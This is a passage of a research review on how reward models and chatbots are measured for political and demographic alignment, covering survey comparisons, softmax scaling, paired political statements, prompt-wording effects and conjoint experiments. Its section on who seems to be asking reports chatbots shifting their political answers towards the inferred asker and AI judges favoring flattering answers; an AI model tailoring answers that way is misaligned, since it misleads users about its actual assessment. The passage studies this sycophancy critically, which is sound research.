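The Friedman statistic of 295.7 and the average correlation of 0.67 express the same result. With seven models and 60 groups, the statistic would average 59 if every model ranked the groups at random, and it would be 7 × 59 = 413 if all the rankings were identical. The ratio 295.7/413 is 0.716, which gives an average correlation of (7 × 0.716 − 1)/6 = 0.67. An appendix gives the same statistic for PRISM, but the correlation calculated from it matches the one for OpinionQA.

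The best-matched groups were Southerners and people with less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, as did people who didn't identify as Democrats, Republicans, or independents. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low, though sampling noise may partly explain the results for the smallest religious groups.

The models agreed most about the order of income groups, with an average correlation of 0.91, followed by political parties at 0.83 and age groups at 0.80. They agreed much less about regions (0.45) and levels of education (0.42), the traits behind Elle's main finding. For traits with only two groups, two models can only agree completely or disagree completely, so the average depends on how the seven models split. The 0.43 for sex means that six models were closer to one sex and one model to the other. The average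 for US citizenship was only 0.05, even though five of the seven models were closer to the same group.

### Why the order of groups may not reflect shared opinions

Elle considers relative alignment the more important finding, arguing that training depends on how a preference model ranks answers, so models with the same rankings will produce the same chatbot whatever the size of their scores. This is true when a developer uses the preference model only to pick the best of several drafts. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores also matter, as the formula from Rafailov and colleagues shows, although a developer can offset a uniform change of scale by adjusting β.

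A larger problem is that relative alignment ranks groups of people, while training uses a ranking of answers, which doesn't determine the ranking of groups. Multiplying all the scores in the robot example by three would leave the model's ranking of answers unchanged, but the softmax shares would become 8%, 64%, 27% and 1%. The alignment score with Group A would fall from 0.95 to 0.84, and the score with Group B would rise from 0.90 to 0.97, so the model would now be closer to Group B.

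Training does not determine which multiple of the scores is right for comparison with a survey, because the gaps between scores reflect how consistently the labeler chose, not how evenly the public is divided. Elle put the raw scores into the softmax, which is a reasonable default, but a different scale could have changed both the alignment scores and the order of the groups.

The agreement among the seven models could have the same cause. If a model's scores for the answers to a question are close together, the softmax gives a nearly flat distribution, which will be closest to those of the groups that are most evenly divided. Seven such models would rank the groups similarly even if they had no preferences in common. The next section examines this distortion.

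Results for language models are compatible with this explanation. Santurkar and colleagues found that untuned base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, much like Elle's preference models. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and richer people. One of these, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, so its distributions were far from flat.

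The differences between groups were also small. The base model ada had an alignment score of 0.833 with the lowest income group and 0.807 with the highest, while text-davinci-003 had 0.692 and 0.708. The preference models might resemble base models because they kept the base models' opinions, or because both produce fairly flat distributions. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

Some evidence of shared bias doesn't depend on the softmax. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared the average scores that eight leading preference models gave to different groups. Scores from one, Nemotron-4-340B, correlated above 0.8 with those from five of the other seven. The researchers suggest that similar training data and methods may be responsible. But a group's average score doesn't measure agreement with its opinions, so the finding doesn't confirm that preference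 models side with Southerners or people on low incomes.

The format of the questions may also have affected the results. Elle used one format throughout the main experiments and varied it only for the robot question, changing the order of the options, their labels and how much of the question the text repeated. These changes made no significant difference to how the models ranked the answers, but the other 492 questions cover subjects on which the wording may matter more.

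### Telling the model which group to answer for

Elle then tested whether naming a group in the prompt made a model match that group better. One prompt included a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female." Another told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, and a third put a question about the trait, with its answer, before the survey question.

The differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.086 for the self-description, 0.148 for the instruction to answer as a member of the group, and 0.064 for the question and answer. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. All three were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with thousands of comparisons.

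These effect sizes come from a test for change in either direction, so they don't show that the prompts helped. When Elle ranked the versions by how well they matched the target group, most models did better without a prompt. The prompts seemed to have little effect on Beaver, DeBERTa and Pythia 7B.

Language models had responded somewhat better to similar prompts. Santurkar and colleagues found that, on 500 questions that often divide Americans, most models' answers moved modestly towards those of the group named in the prompt. The match usually improved by about the same amount for every group, so the models still matched the same groups worst.

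In 1978 Christopher Achen distinguished a representative's proximity to constituents from responsiveness, which is how far the representative's position shifts when constituents' opinions differ. A politician can be close to the voters by luck, or follow every change in their opinions while still holding a position far from theirs. Matsusaka (2025), studying legislators' votes and referendums, concluded that responsiveness does not reliably predict congruence. In this experiment, the alignment score measures proximity and the prompts test responsiveness, so a preference model that happens to match one group may still be useless for predicting what another group wants.

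Preference models can respond to personal details even though the effect here was weak. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by changing only the race or sex mentioned in the prompt. The model gave identical answers systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. But a detail changes an opinion distribution only if it raises some answers' scores more than others, because an equal increase cancels out in the softmax.

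### Whether AI feedback made a difference

Elle chose the seven models for their performance on RewardBench, a benchmark for preference models. She didn't compare them by who supplied their training data, but the available documentation allows a rough sorting. Starling learned from GPT-4's rankings. Ultra learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's judgments, and from several other feedback datasets, according to the software company PromptLayer.

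Beaver comes from a Peking University project on learning from human feedback. The two Pythia models come from OpenAssistant, an open project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations. OpenAssistant lists its own conversations first among the training data for the larger model.

DeBERTa, also from OpenAssistant, is labelled as trained on human feedback, but OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* lists a set of synthetic pairs in its training data alongside two sets of human comparisons. The model predicted the preferred answer in 99.85% of the synthetic test pairs, but in only 59% and 67% of the human ones. The developers suspected that a superficial pattern revealed the right answer in the synthetic pairs.

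The training data for LLM-Blender combine four sets of human preferences with UltraFeedback and the same synthetic pairs. Unlike the other models, LLM-Blender takes two answers at once and compares them, according to a description hosted by AlphaNeural, so it is unclear what its score for a single survey answer means.

| Model | Main source of comparisons | Alignment score on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
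| Pythia 7B | People, at least in part | 0.930 |
| Starling | GPT-4 | 0.893 |
| Ultra | GPT-4, with other feedback data | 0.887 |
| DeBERTa | People, with synthetic pairs | 0.853 |
| Pythia 1B | Probably people | 0.833 |
| LLM-Blender | People, with some GPT-4 and synthetic pairs | 0.809 |
| Beaver | People | 0.732 |

Starling and Ultra average 0.890, and the other five models average 0.831. This difference could easily be due to chance, because four of the 21 possible pairs of models average at least 0.890. Even if Starling and Ultra had ranked first and second, a pair picked at random would have a one in 21 chance of doing the same.

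The two models trained on AI feedback are also the only two of the seven built on Llama 2. The base model could well matter, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that preference models' values differ according to the base model, as a later section describes. The two Pythia models, which come from the same project and differ in size, are 0.097 apart, more than the gap between the two kinds of feedback.

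Elle's tests for stereotypes don't resolve the matter either. One of them, BBQ, includes questions such as whether a Christian man or a Muslim man planted a bomb. Some can be answered from the text, and for the rest the only correct reply is that nobody can tell. Ultra, Starling and LLM-Blender, the three models with GPT-4 judgments in their training data, did well. But doing well on BBQ takes careful reading, so the result may reflect ability more than values. In StereoSet, where the choice is between a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence, Ultra and LLM-Blender preferred the stereotype.

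These seven models therefore can't settle whether AI feedback changes whose opinions a preference model resembles. They are also old, as Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (2025) has since audited a range of preference models across nine personal attributes and again found that they agree with some groups more than others. Adding more published models would be of limited help while developers keep changing the base model, the prompts and the labels together. Settling the question would take a controlled experiment that trains two copies of a base model on the same answer pairs, one with labels from people and the other with labels from an AI.

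## Political lean on paired statements, and how far the questioning produces the result

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, seven preference models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that three preference models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topics, which points towards a different population. One model, Ultra, was in both studies. Both findings could be true, because less educated Southerners are not all conservative. But a developer who read only one study would probably wrongly predict the political lean found in the other. The tests are also very different, and each could produce a lean that has little to do with the model's training.

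### 13,855 matched pairs

Fulay and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to generate TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on one topic. In a pair about regulation, the left-leaning statement is "Increase regulations on businesses to protect consumers and the environment" and the right-leaning one is "Reduce regulations on businesses to promote innovation and economic growth."

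Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement that was apolitical or took the wrong side. They also had a small language model, Gemma 2B, classify every statement. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones a 65% probability of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements may therefore be milder or more ambiguous than their partners. One uses language more typical of the left to defend parents' freedom to choose early education.

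The preference model scores every statement, and the researchers subtract the average score of the right-leaning statements from that of the left-leaning ones. They divide the difference by the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within each side, to get an effect size that doesn't depend on the model's scoring scale. If the scores on each side follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen left-leaning statement scores higher than a randomly chosen right-leaning one about 64% of the time. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the effect size increased with model size.

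| Model | Parameters | Main source of comparisons | Left lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, large version | about 0.4 billion | People, with synthetic pairs | Smallest |
| RAFT | 3 billion | People | Middle |
| Ultra | 13 billion | GPT-4, with other feedback data | Largest |

Fulay and colleagues describe all three preference models as trained on human preferences, but Ultra learned largely from GPT-4's judgments. Ultra also leaned furthest left. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI feedback, because Ultra is also the largest of the three and has a different base model. The link with size is uncertain too, since with only three models, leftward lean would increase with size one time in six by chance.

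The lean varied by topic. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much a statement's political side changed its score on each topic. The left-leaning statements' advantage on a topic is the overall effect of side plus the effect for that topic. The right-hand column below covers models the researchers trained themselves, which the next part describes.

| Topic | Three published models | Models trained on true and false statements |
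|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Labor unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The figures are in units of the models' scores, so they can be compared within a column but not between columns. Both sets of models favored the right-leaning position on taxes. A single left–right number would hide this exception, and a developer who corrected for the average lean would push the scores on taxes further right.

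Fulay and colleagues didn't ask people to choose between the paired statements in TwinViews, so a left lean in the scores doesn't mean that a model is to the left of the public. Suppose 65% of a country's adults prefer the left-leaning statement in a pair. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference model that reproduced this split would score that statement ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, higher than the other. The test would count this gap as left-wing bias even though the model matched the public. The published models leaned furthest left on climate change, and the same may be true of many populations.

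### Models that learned only to tell true from false

Human and AI raters judge answers for many qualities at once, so we can't tell from their ratings what causes a political lean. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained preference models on pairs of one true and one false answer. They used four datasets: Wikipedia facts about people and things, school science questions, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. On each dataset they trained three sizes of Pythia, a model family whose pretraining data is public, and repeated every run on five splits of the dataset.

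In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the models scored left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean also usually grew with size. If the 12 results were independent and each equally likely to lean left or right, 11 or more would lean left only about 0.3% of the time. But they are not independent, because all the models come from one family and scored the same GPT-3.5 statements. A quirk of the model family or the statements could push all the results in the same direction.

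One of two explanations the researchers tested was that political content in the datasets caused the lean. They searched for political keywords and checked the matches by hand, which flagged about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others. The science questions, for example, included 35 about climate change. The lean in the 11 combinations appeared even though the researchers had removed this material before training.

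The other possible explanation was that the models were responding to style. If words like "not" are more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a model could learn to penalize those words and so score right-leaning statements lower. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words, so it can learn such patterns but has no broader knowledge of language. It showed a similar lean on the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, so style may explain that part of the result. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to that of the Pythia models.

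The classifier can't detect a tone that doesn't depend on particular phrases. GPT-3.5 may still have written its left-leaning statements in a tone closer to that of textbooks and encyclopedias, and the larger Pythia models may have detected it.

Associations learned in pretraining may also explain the lean. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning but factually defensible answers about economics, and its answers on criminal justice and the environment also moved right. Training on left-leaning economics answers moved them left. Even training on 100 answers about music produced political shifts; one version used country and the other used pop, indie and hip-hop. If a base model has learned that certain facts, tastes and opinions tend to occur together, training it on one can shift it toward the others. The parallel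 is imperfect because Graham and colleagues slanted their datasets on purpose and studied a chatbot rather than a preference model. But the same mechanism could allow truthfulness data to produce a political lean without any political content.

### Nearly even answers and the closest group

The Pew comparison has a different weakness. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 language models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled "A". Averaging over different answer orders canceled out this tendency, and the base models then gave every answer almost the same probability, whatever the question.

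A model that spreads its probability evenly will look closest to the group whose members are most evenly divided. In an invented example, a preference model scores the four answers to "Should the government do more to reduce differences in income?" at 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1.

| Answer | Model | Liberal group | Conservative group | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 27.6% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
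| Agree | 24.9% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Disagree | 24.9% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Strongly disagree | 22.6% | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Normalized entropy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Normalized entropy measures how even a distribution is. For k answers with shares p,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ln p_i$$

It is 1 when every answer has the same share and 0 when everyone gives the same answer.

The model scores the liberal group's favorite answer highest, but its Wasserstein alignment score is higher with the conservative group (0.925) than with the liberal one (0.725), because the conservatives are almost evenly divided. The same model would lean left on TwinViews, so the two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same preferences.

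An even split would align with each group about as well as the model does, scoring 0.950 with the conservatives and 0.700 with the liberals. Subtracting these figures from the model's gives the contribution of its preferences, which is +0.025 for the liberal group and −0.025 for the conservative one. The direction of these differences now agrees with the scores.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real surveys. On the Pew polls in OpinionQA, every model they tested was closer to an even split than to any of the 60 groups, and the groups with the most even answers ranked as the best represented. These were people on low incomes among the income groups and moderates among the political groups. GPT-4 resembled the census population more than most models did, but it was closer to that population than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

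These groups match part of the ranking in *Reward Model Perspectives*, where people on low incomes ranked high and people with strong political views ranked low. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' examples don't cover region or education, so it is untested whether evenly split answers also explain the result for less educated Southerners. Elle reported no even-split baseline, but anyone could calculate one from the public data without new model runs.

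The problem applies to preference models because the distance measure causes it, however a model answers. Multiplying a model's scores, as in the robot example, can change which group looks closest, so whether the problem affects a particular model depends on how far apart its scores are. The habit of choosing "A" is less of a concern because Elle's models scored the text of each answer instead of choosing a letter. The numbered list of options in the prompt could still have influenced them.

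Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggest that the order and labels of the answers could explain Santurkar and colleagues' finding that human feedback moved OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. For example, Llama 2 70B Chat seemed not to favor the most evenly divided groups when the researchers used a single answer order, but it followed the usual pattern once they averaged over many orders.

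### Wording, order and format

Small changes to a question can also greatly shift a chatbot's apparent politics. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with 62 propositions and places them on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian axes. The paper reviews 12 earlier papers that gave the quiz to language models. Ten used prompts meant to force a choice, and none had shown that the results would hold after rewording.

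Without such prompts, many of the ten chatbots tested wouldn't choose. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answer to any proposition, and even the most compliant model failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. In most of the invalid answers, the models said that an AI has no opinions, and in many of these they then gave arguments for both sides.

The researchers next forced Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to choose an answer to each proposition, and worded the question ten ways. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score further left, from −3.6 to −6.0. For both models, the two most different results were further apart than the quiz placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Mistral agreed with 14 of the 62 propositions under some wordings and disagreed with them under others, and GPT-3.5 did the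 same with 23.

Switching from multiple choice to free writing also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the quiz but mostly disagreed with them when asked to write an opinion piece or a blog post, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), a comparison of survey instruments, likewise shows GPT-3.5 taking opposite positions on government assistance on a Political Compass item and a World Values Survey item.

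Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effects of question format with differences between countries. They gave five newer chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionsQA. They reversed the order of the answers and varied whether the chatbot had to reply with a number or the text of an answer. With answers rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a chatbot's answers by more than that, so format alone could determine which country it seemed to resemble.

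Preference models avoid some of these problems. They output a score for any text, so there are no refusals. Scoring involves no sampling, so the same text gets the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. Equal scores for two answers can serve as a neutral response, which the Political Compass Test doesn't offer.

Wording remains a serious problem because preference models are meant to distinguish well-written answers from poor ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four preference models and found that they favored jargon and vague statements much more than people did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) warns that preference models may respond to assertiveness, sentiment or a lack of hedging, regardless of accuracy. Any of these tendencies could look like a political preference if one side's statements had more of the favored quality.

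The left-leaning and right-leaning statements in TwinViews probably don't differ much in length. In five pairs that Fulay and colleagues print, the left-leaning statements total 64 words and the right-leaning ones 63. Tone is harder to match. In the pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement promises jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one complains that subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". A model that had learned to reward a constructive tone would score the first statement higher even if it had learned no preference about energy policy.

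Social approval could have a similar effect. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) identified the most socially acceptable answer to questions from an American election survey and a survey covering European countries. Wherever a question had such an answer, it was also the more left-leaning one. Their experiments concern chatbots imitating survey respondents, but because of this overlap, training a preference model to reward inoffensive answers could also raise its scores for left-leaning ones.

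Elle checked format only on the question about robots and jobs, so the check can't rule out wording effects on subjects such as abortion or immigration, where word choice can signal a political side.

### Who seems to be asking

A chatbot may also adapt its answers to the person it appears to be talking to. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 587 survey items: 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, the 62 Political Compass propositions, and 25 questions from a Pew quiz on political types. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Others presented the asker as a progressive Democrat or an academic auditor, or did not identify the asker.

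| Asker | Share of the 500 Pew questions on which a chatbot was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the chatbot, and moved all six closer to Republicans on most questions. Introducing the asker as an academic auditor changed the share by no more than five points. The chatbots shifted about eight times as far towards a conservative asker as towards a progressive one, measured by the average distance from each party's answers.

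Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the chatbots assume the asker is left-leaning when the prompt doesn't say who is asking. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the chatbots chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time with no stated asker, 87% with a progressive asker and 19% with a conservative one. When asked to describe the unnamed person, they usually described a researcher, pollster or academic.

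A simpler possibility is that a chatbot reads "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to give a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel reject this as the whole explanation, partly because the chatbots that started furthest left moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. But that pattern would also appear if the introduction led all the chatbots to roughly the same conservative answers, since those starting further left would have further to move. The eight-to-one ratio has a similar weakness, because chatbots that already side with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions have little room to move left.

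Researchers have long known that people in surveys also adjust their answers to the interviewer. A 1988 study by Anderson, Silver and Abramson, for example, examined how an interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers about race. Törnberg and Schimmel draw this parallel but didn't test people, so their experiment can't show how much larger the chatbots' shift is than a human one. The problem is worse in a chatbot audit that uses one prompt, which is like a poll in which a single interviewer questions everyone. A national poll normally uses many interviewers, so some of their effects cancel out and researchers can estimate the rest.

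Preference models seem less sensitive to who is asking, although the evidence is thin. Elle's self-descriptions barely changed the alignment scores, but they covered 12 traits, so averaging could have hidden a strong reaction to politics. TwinViews largely avoids the issue because its statements don't mention an asker.

The asker's identity could still affect the comparisons a preference model learns from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that AI judges favored flattering or agreeable answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a user mentions being a Republican, an AI labeler reading the conversation may pick the answer that agrees with the user, and the preference model may learn to do the same. The preference model's political lean would then vary from user to user, and a test that doesn't state who is asking would not detect this variation.

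### Checks from survey research

Survey researchers deal with these problems by varying the questionnaire. In a split ballot, they give different versions of a question to two randomly chosen halves of a sample, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the wording. They need two halves because people remember the first version. A preference model scores each text with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give it every version of every question. Four answers can be ordered in only 24 ways, and averaging the scores over all 24 removes the effect of order.

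Reversed wording separates opinion from tone. The table shows invented scores for four statements about clean energy.

| | Sounds positive | Sounds negative |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | "Clean-energy subsidies create jobs." 2.0 | "Ending clean-energy subsidies would destroy jobs." 1.1 |
| Right-leaning | "Ending clean-energy subsidies would save money." 1.7 | "Clean-energy subsidies waste money." 0.8 |

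A test with only the positive left-leaning statement and the negative right-leaning one would show a left lean of 1.2. Averaged over tone, the left-leaning statements score 1.55 and the right-leaning ones 1.25, a lean of 0.3. The other 0.9 comes from tone. Chapala and colleagues got mixed results when they tried reversal on chatbots. Reversing a statement can also easily change its meaning by accident, so people should check that the reversed versions still express the same position.

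A researcher can show how precise a result is by writing ten paraphrases of each question and reporting the range of results instead of a single number. The range has to be small compared with the differences between groups. In Santurkar and colleagues' results, for example, the base model ada's alignment with the richest and poorest Americans differed by only 0.026, so a change of wording that moved the scores by 0.03 could reverse which group it aligned with more.

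Every comparison that turns scores into an opinion distribution should include the even-split baseline. Researchers can also vary the stated asker, as Törnberg and Schimmel did, and report the resulting shift alongside the average. The most useful addition to TwinViews would be a human sample. If a few thousand people in several countries chose between the statements in each pair, researchers could see whether a model leans left of a given public or agrees with it.

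### Which findings hold across methods

Chatbots' left lean on American politics appears consistently across tests as long as the prompt doesn't identify the asker as conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel found it with all three of their instruments. It appeared on the Political Compass Test even though the quiz has 36 right-leaning propositions and 20 left-leaning ones, so a tendency to agree would move a chatbot's score to the right. Both models that Röttger and colleagues tested stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) had chatbots write policy recommendations for the United States instead of using a questionnaire. GPT-4o mini, which may have a lean of its own, rated most of the recommendations as left-leaning, with a generally milder lean in base models.

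The size of the chatbots' left lean is much less certain. Changing the wording of the questions can shift their measured positions by more than the distance between two presidential candidates, and adding one sentence about the person asking can move them to the other side of the political spectrum. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting in which a researcher tested the model, such as help with writing an opinion piece.

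The evidence that preference models lean left comes from one collection of statements, all written by GPT-3.5. The lean appeared in three published models and in nearly all the models trained on facts, though statements about taxes were a consistent exception. This is reasonable evidence that these models score such left-leaning statements higher, but nobody has yet shown that the lean persists when the wording is reversed. The evidence that the models are close to less educated Southerners is weaker, because evenly spread scores could produce that result even in a model with no opinions.

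Neither finding links the lean to AI feedback. Most of the Pythia models leaned left even though they learned from facts, with no human or AI rater choosing between political opinions. So when a preference model trained on an AI's comparisons shows the same lean, its base model is as plausible a source as the AI labeler.

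## Conjoint experiments as a test of trade-offs

The paired statements in TwinViews differ in tone and vocabulary as well as politics, so a gap in scores could come from any of the three. Survey researchers have the same problem when they describe an immigrant to respondents and change the person's name, face and country together. A conjoint experiment avoids this by having people choose between options whose features vary randomly and independently.

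Conjoint experiments suit preference models because they ask people to pick one of two options, the same task that produces the models' training data. They also reveal priorities that can't be learned from separate questions. Most people would probably agree, if asked about each separately, that an assistant should be honest and that it should be kind. To learn how much honesty they would give up for kindness, a researcher has to offer them a choice between a frank but harsh answer and a kind but evasive one.

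### How a conjoint experiment works

Market researchers adopted conjoint analysis in the early 1970s to measure what consumers want from a product. Political scientists mostly follow the version that Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto set out in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). In one of their experiments, 311 people recruited through MTurk chose between imaginary candidates for US president. Each profile listed eight features. Religion, education, profession, income, race and age had six possible levels each, while gender and military service had two. A computer drew every level at random, and each respondent judged six pairs of profiles.

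These features allow 186,624 different candidates, but the respondents judged only 1,733 pairs, far too few to compare particular candidates. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore estimated the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much a change in one feature alters the chance that people choose a profile, averaged over everything else. Let t₁ and t₀ be two levels of a feature, s the profile's other features, and o the opposing profile. Then

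$$\mathrm{AMCE}(t_1,t_0)=\sum_{s,o}\left[P(\text{chosen}\mid t_1,s,o)-P(\text{chosen}\mid t_0,s,o)\right]p(s,o)$$

For income, the AMCE is the average difference between a candidate's chance of winning when rich and when poor, with the opponent and the candidate's other features held fixed. The average covers all combinations of candidate and opponent, weighting each by how often it occurs, p(s, o). When the computer draws income independently of all the other features, the estimate is the share of rich candidates that respondents chose minus the share of poor candidates they chose. Each of these shares is called a marginal mean.

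The estimate depends on three assumptions. Respondents must judge a pair the same way whatever pairs they saw before, and swapping the two profiles on the screen must not change their choice. The researcher must also assign attribute levels at random, giving every combination under study some chance of appearing. A preference model that scores each answer separately meets the first two assumptions automatically.

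Randomization takes more care with a preference model because the features are part of an answer's text, not separate lines in a table. If the frank answers in an experiment turn out shorter than the gentle ones, frankness and length vary together again. Researchers would need several versions of each answer, matched for length and style, and the human sample should judge the same texts that the model scores.

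The results also depend on the weight given to each combination of attributes. If most of the answers in an experiment were dangerous, safety would probably decide most choices and tone would seem unimportant. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest giving all combinations equal weight unless there is a strong reason not to, and warn that a researcher could choose weights to exaggerate a result. A comparison between a model and a population should use the same weights for both.

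### A preference model and two populations

Suppose users ask an assistant whether to take a job abroad that their parents oppose. The answer puts either the user's or the parents' wishes first, and its tone is either gentle or frank. An invented preference model scores the four versions 1.4, 1.0, 0.4 and 0, in the order of the table. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these scores into each answer's chance of winning each pairing, and an answer paired with itself counts as 50%. People sampled from two invented populations, X and Y, choose between the same answers.

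| Answer | Model: how often it wins | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own wishes, gentle | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Own wishes, frank | 57% | 58% | 42% |
| Parents' wishes, gentle | 43% | 42% | 58% |
| Parents' wishes, frank | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| AMCE of own wishes | +23 points | +24 points | +8 points |
| AMCE of gentle tone | +9 points | +8 points | +24 points |

For the model, the two answers that put the user's wishes first win 61.5% of the time on average and the other two win 38.5%, so the AMCE is 23 points.

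Populations X and Y both favor the user's wishes and a gentle tone, as the model does, and all three agree on the best and worst answers. X and Y differ only on the two answers that offer one of these without the other, so asking about wishes and tone separately could easily have missed the difference. People in X tend to accept a frank tone if the answer follows the user's wishes, while people in Y tend to give up the user's wishes for a gentle tone.

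If each sample had 1,000 people judging six pairs each, the margin of error on an AMCE would be about two points, or somewhat more because one person's choices resemble each other. The model is within one point of X on both features and 15 points from Y. This shows only that, on this dilemma and with these texts, the model balances the two features more like X than Y.

The scale of the scores is a problem here, as it was in the comparison with Pew surveys. Multiplying the model's scores by three would raise its AMCEs to 44 and 17 points, well above those of X, but the ratio between them would stay at about 2.6, compared with 3 for X and one-third for Y. The ratio is therefore a safer basis for comparison than the size of either effect. Counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner would remove the scale problem, but with only two features, any model that ranked the answers in this order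 would get AMCEs of 50 and 25 points, however close its scores were.

### The Moral Machine and the choices of language models

The best-known conjoint experiment on moral choices is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups varied in features such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

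The researchers estimated the effects separately for 130 countries and grouped countries with similar estimates into three clusters, called Western, Eastern and Southern. Visitors in general preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Visitors had found the site themselves and were disproportionately young, male and college-educated, so a country's estimates describe the people there who used the site rather than its adult population.

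Ahmad and Takemoto have since put such dilemmas to about 50 language models in *Large-Scale Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2025). Proprietary models and the larger open ones tended to come closer to the human estimates, though many placed too much weight on particular principles. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Jin and colleagues tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that the match with human choices varied considerably by language. Because the clusters largely agree on the direction of the strongest preferences, a model that gets those directions right will be fairly close to all of them. Naming one country as the closest depends on differences in effect size, where the models deviate most and the self-selected visitors are least reliable as a reference population.

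In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used AMCEs on a wider range of stories. They took 206 stories about causation and moral dilemmas from 24 cognitive science papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each from crowdworkers. The best model, GPT-4, matched the crowdworkers' verdict (yes, no or ambiguous) on only 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones.

The AMCEs helped to locate the disagreements. When people name the cause of an accident, they tend to pick an event that broke a rule over one that was merely unusual. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had a similar tendency, but text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, leaned strongly the other way. Two other models trained on human feedback, Claude and GPT-3.5, also differed from each other. Preference training may therefore change how much weight a model gives a feature without moving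 all models towards the same human pattern.

These effects are less trustworthy than those from a randomized conjoint experiment, because Nie and colleagues used existing stories instead of drawing the features at random. If the stories with unavoidable harm also tended to involve less physical force, the estimate for one feature would include part of the other's effect. People in the study were also more accepting of harmful acts that saved the person acting, while several models leaned towards acts that saved only others. But earlier research on self-driving cars found that people want others to behave more altruistically than they would themselves. A survey to compare with a preference model should therefore ask which answer people want from an assistant, not what they would do in the user's place.

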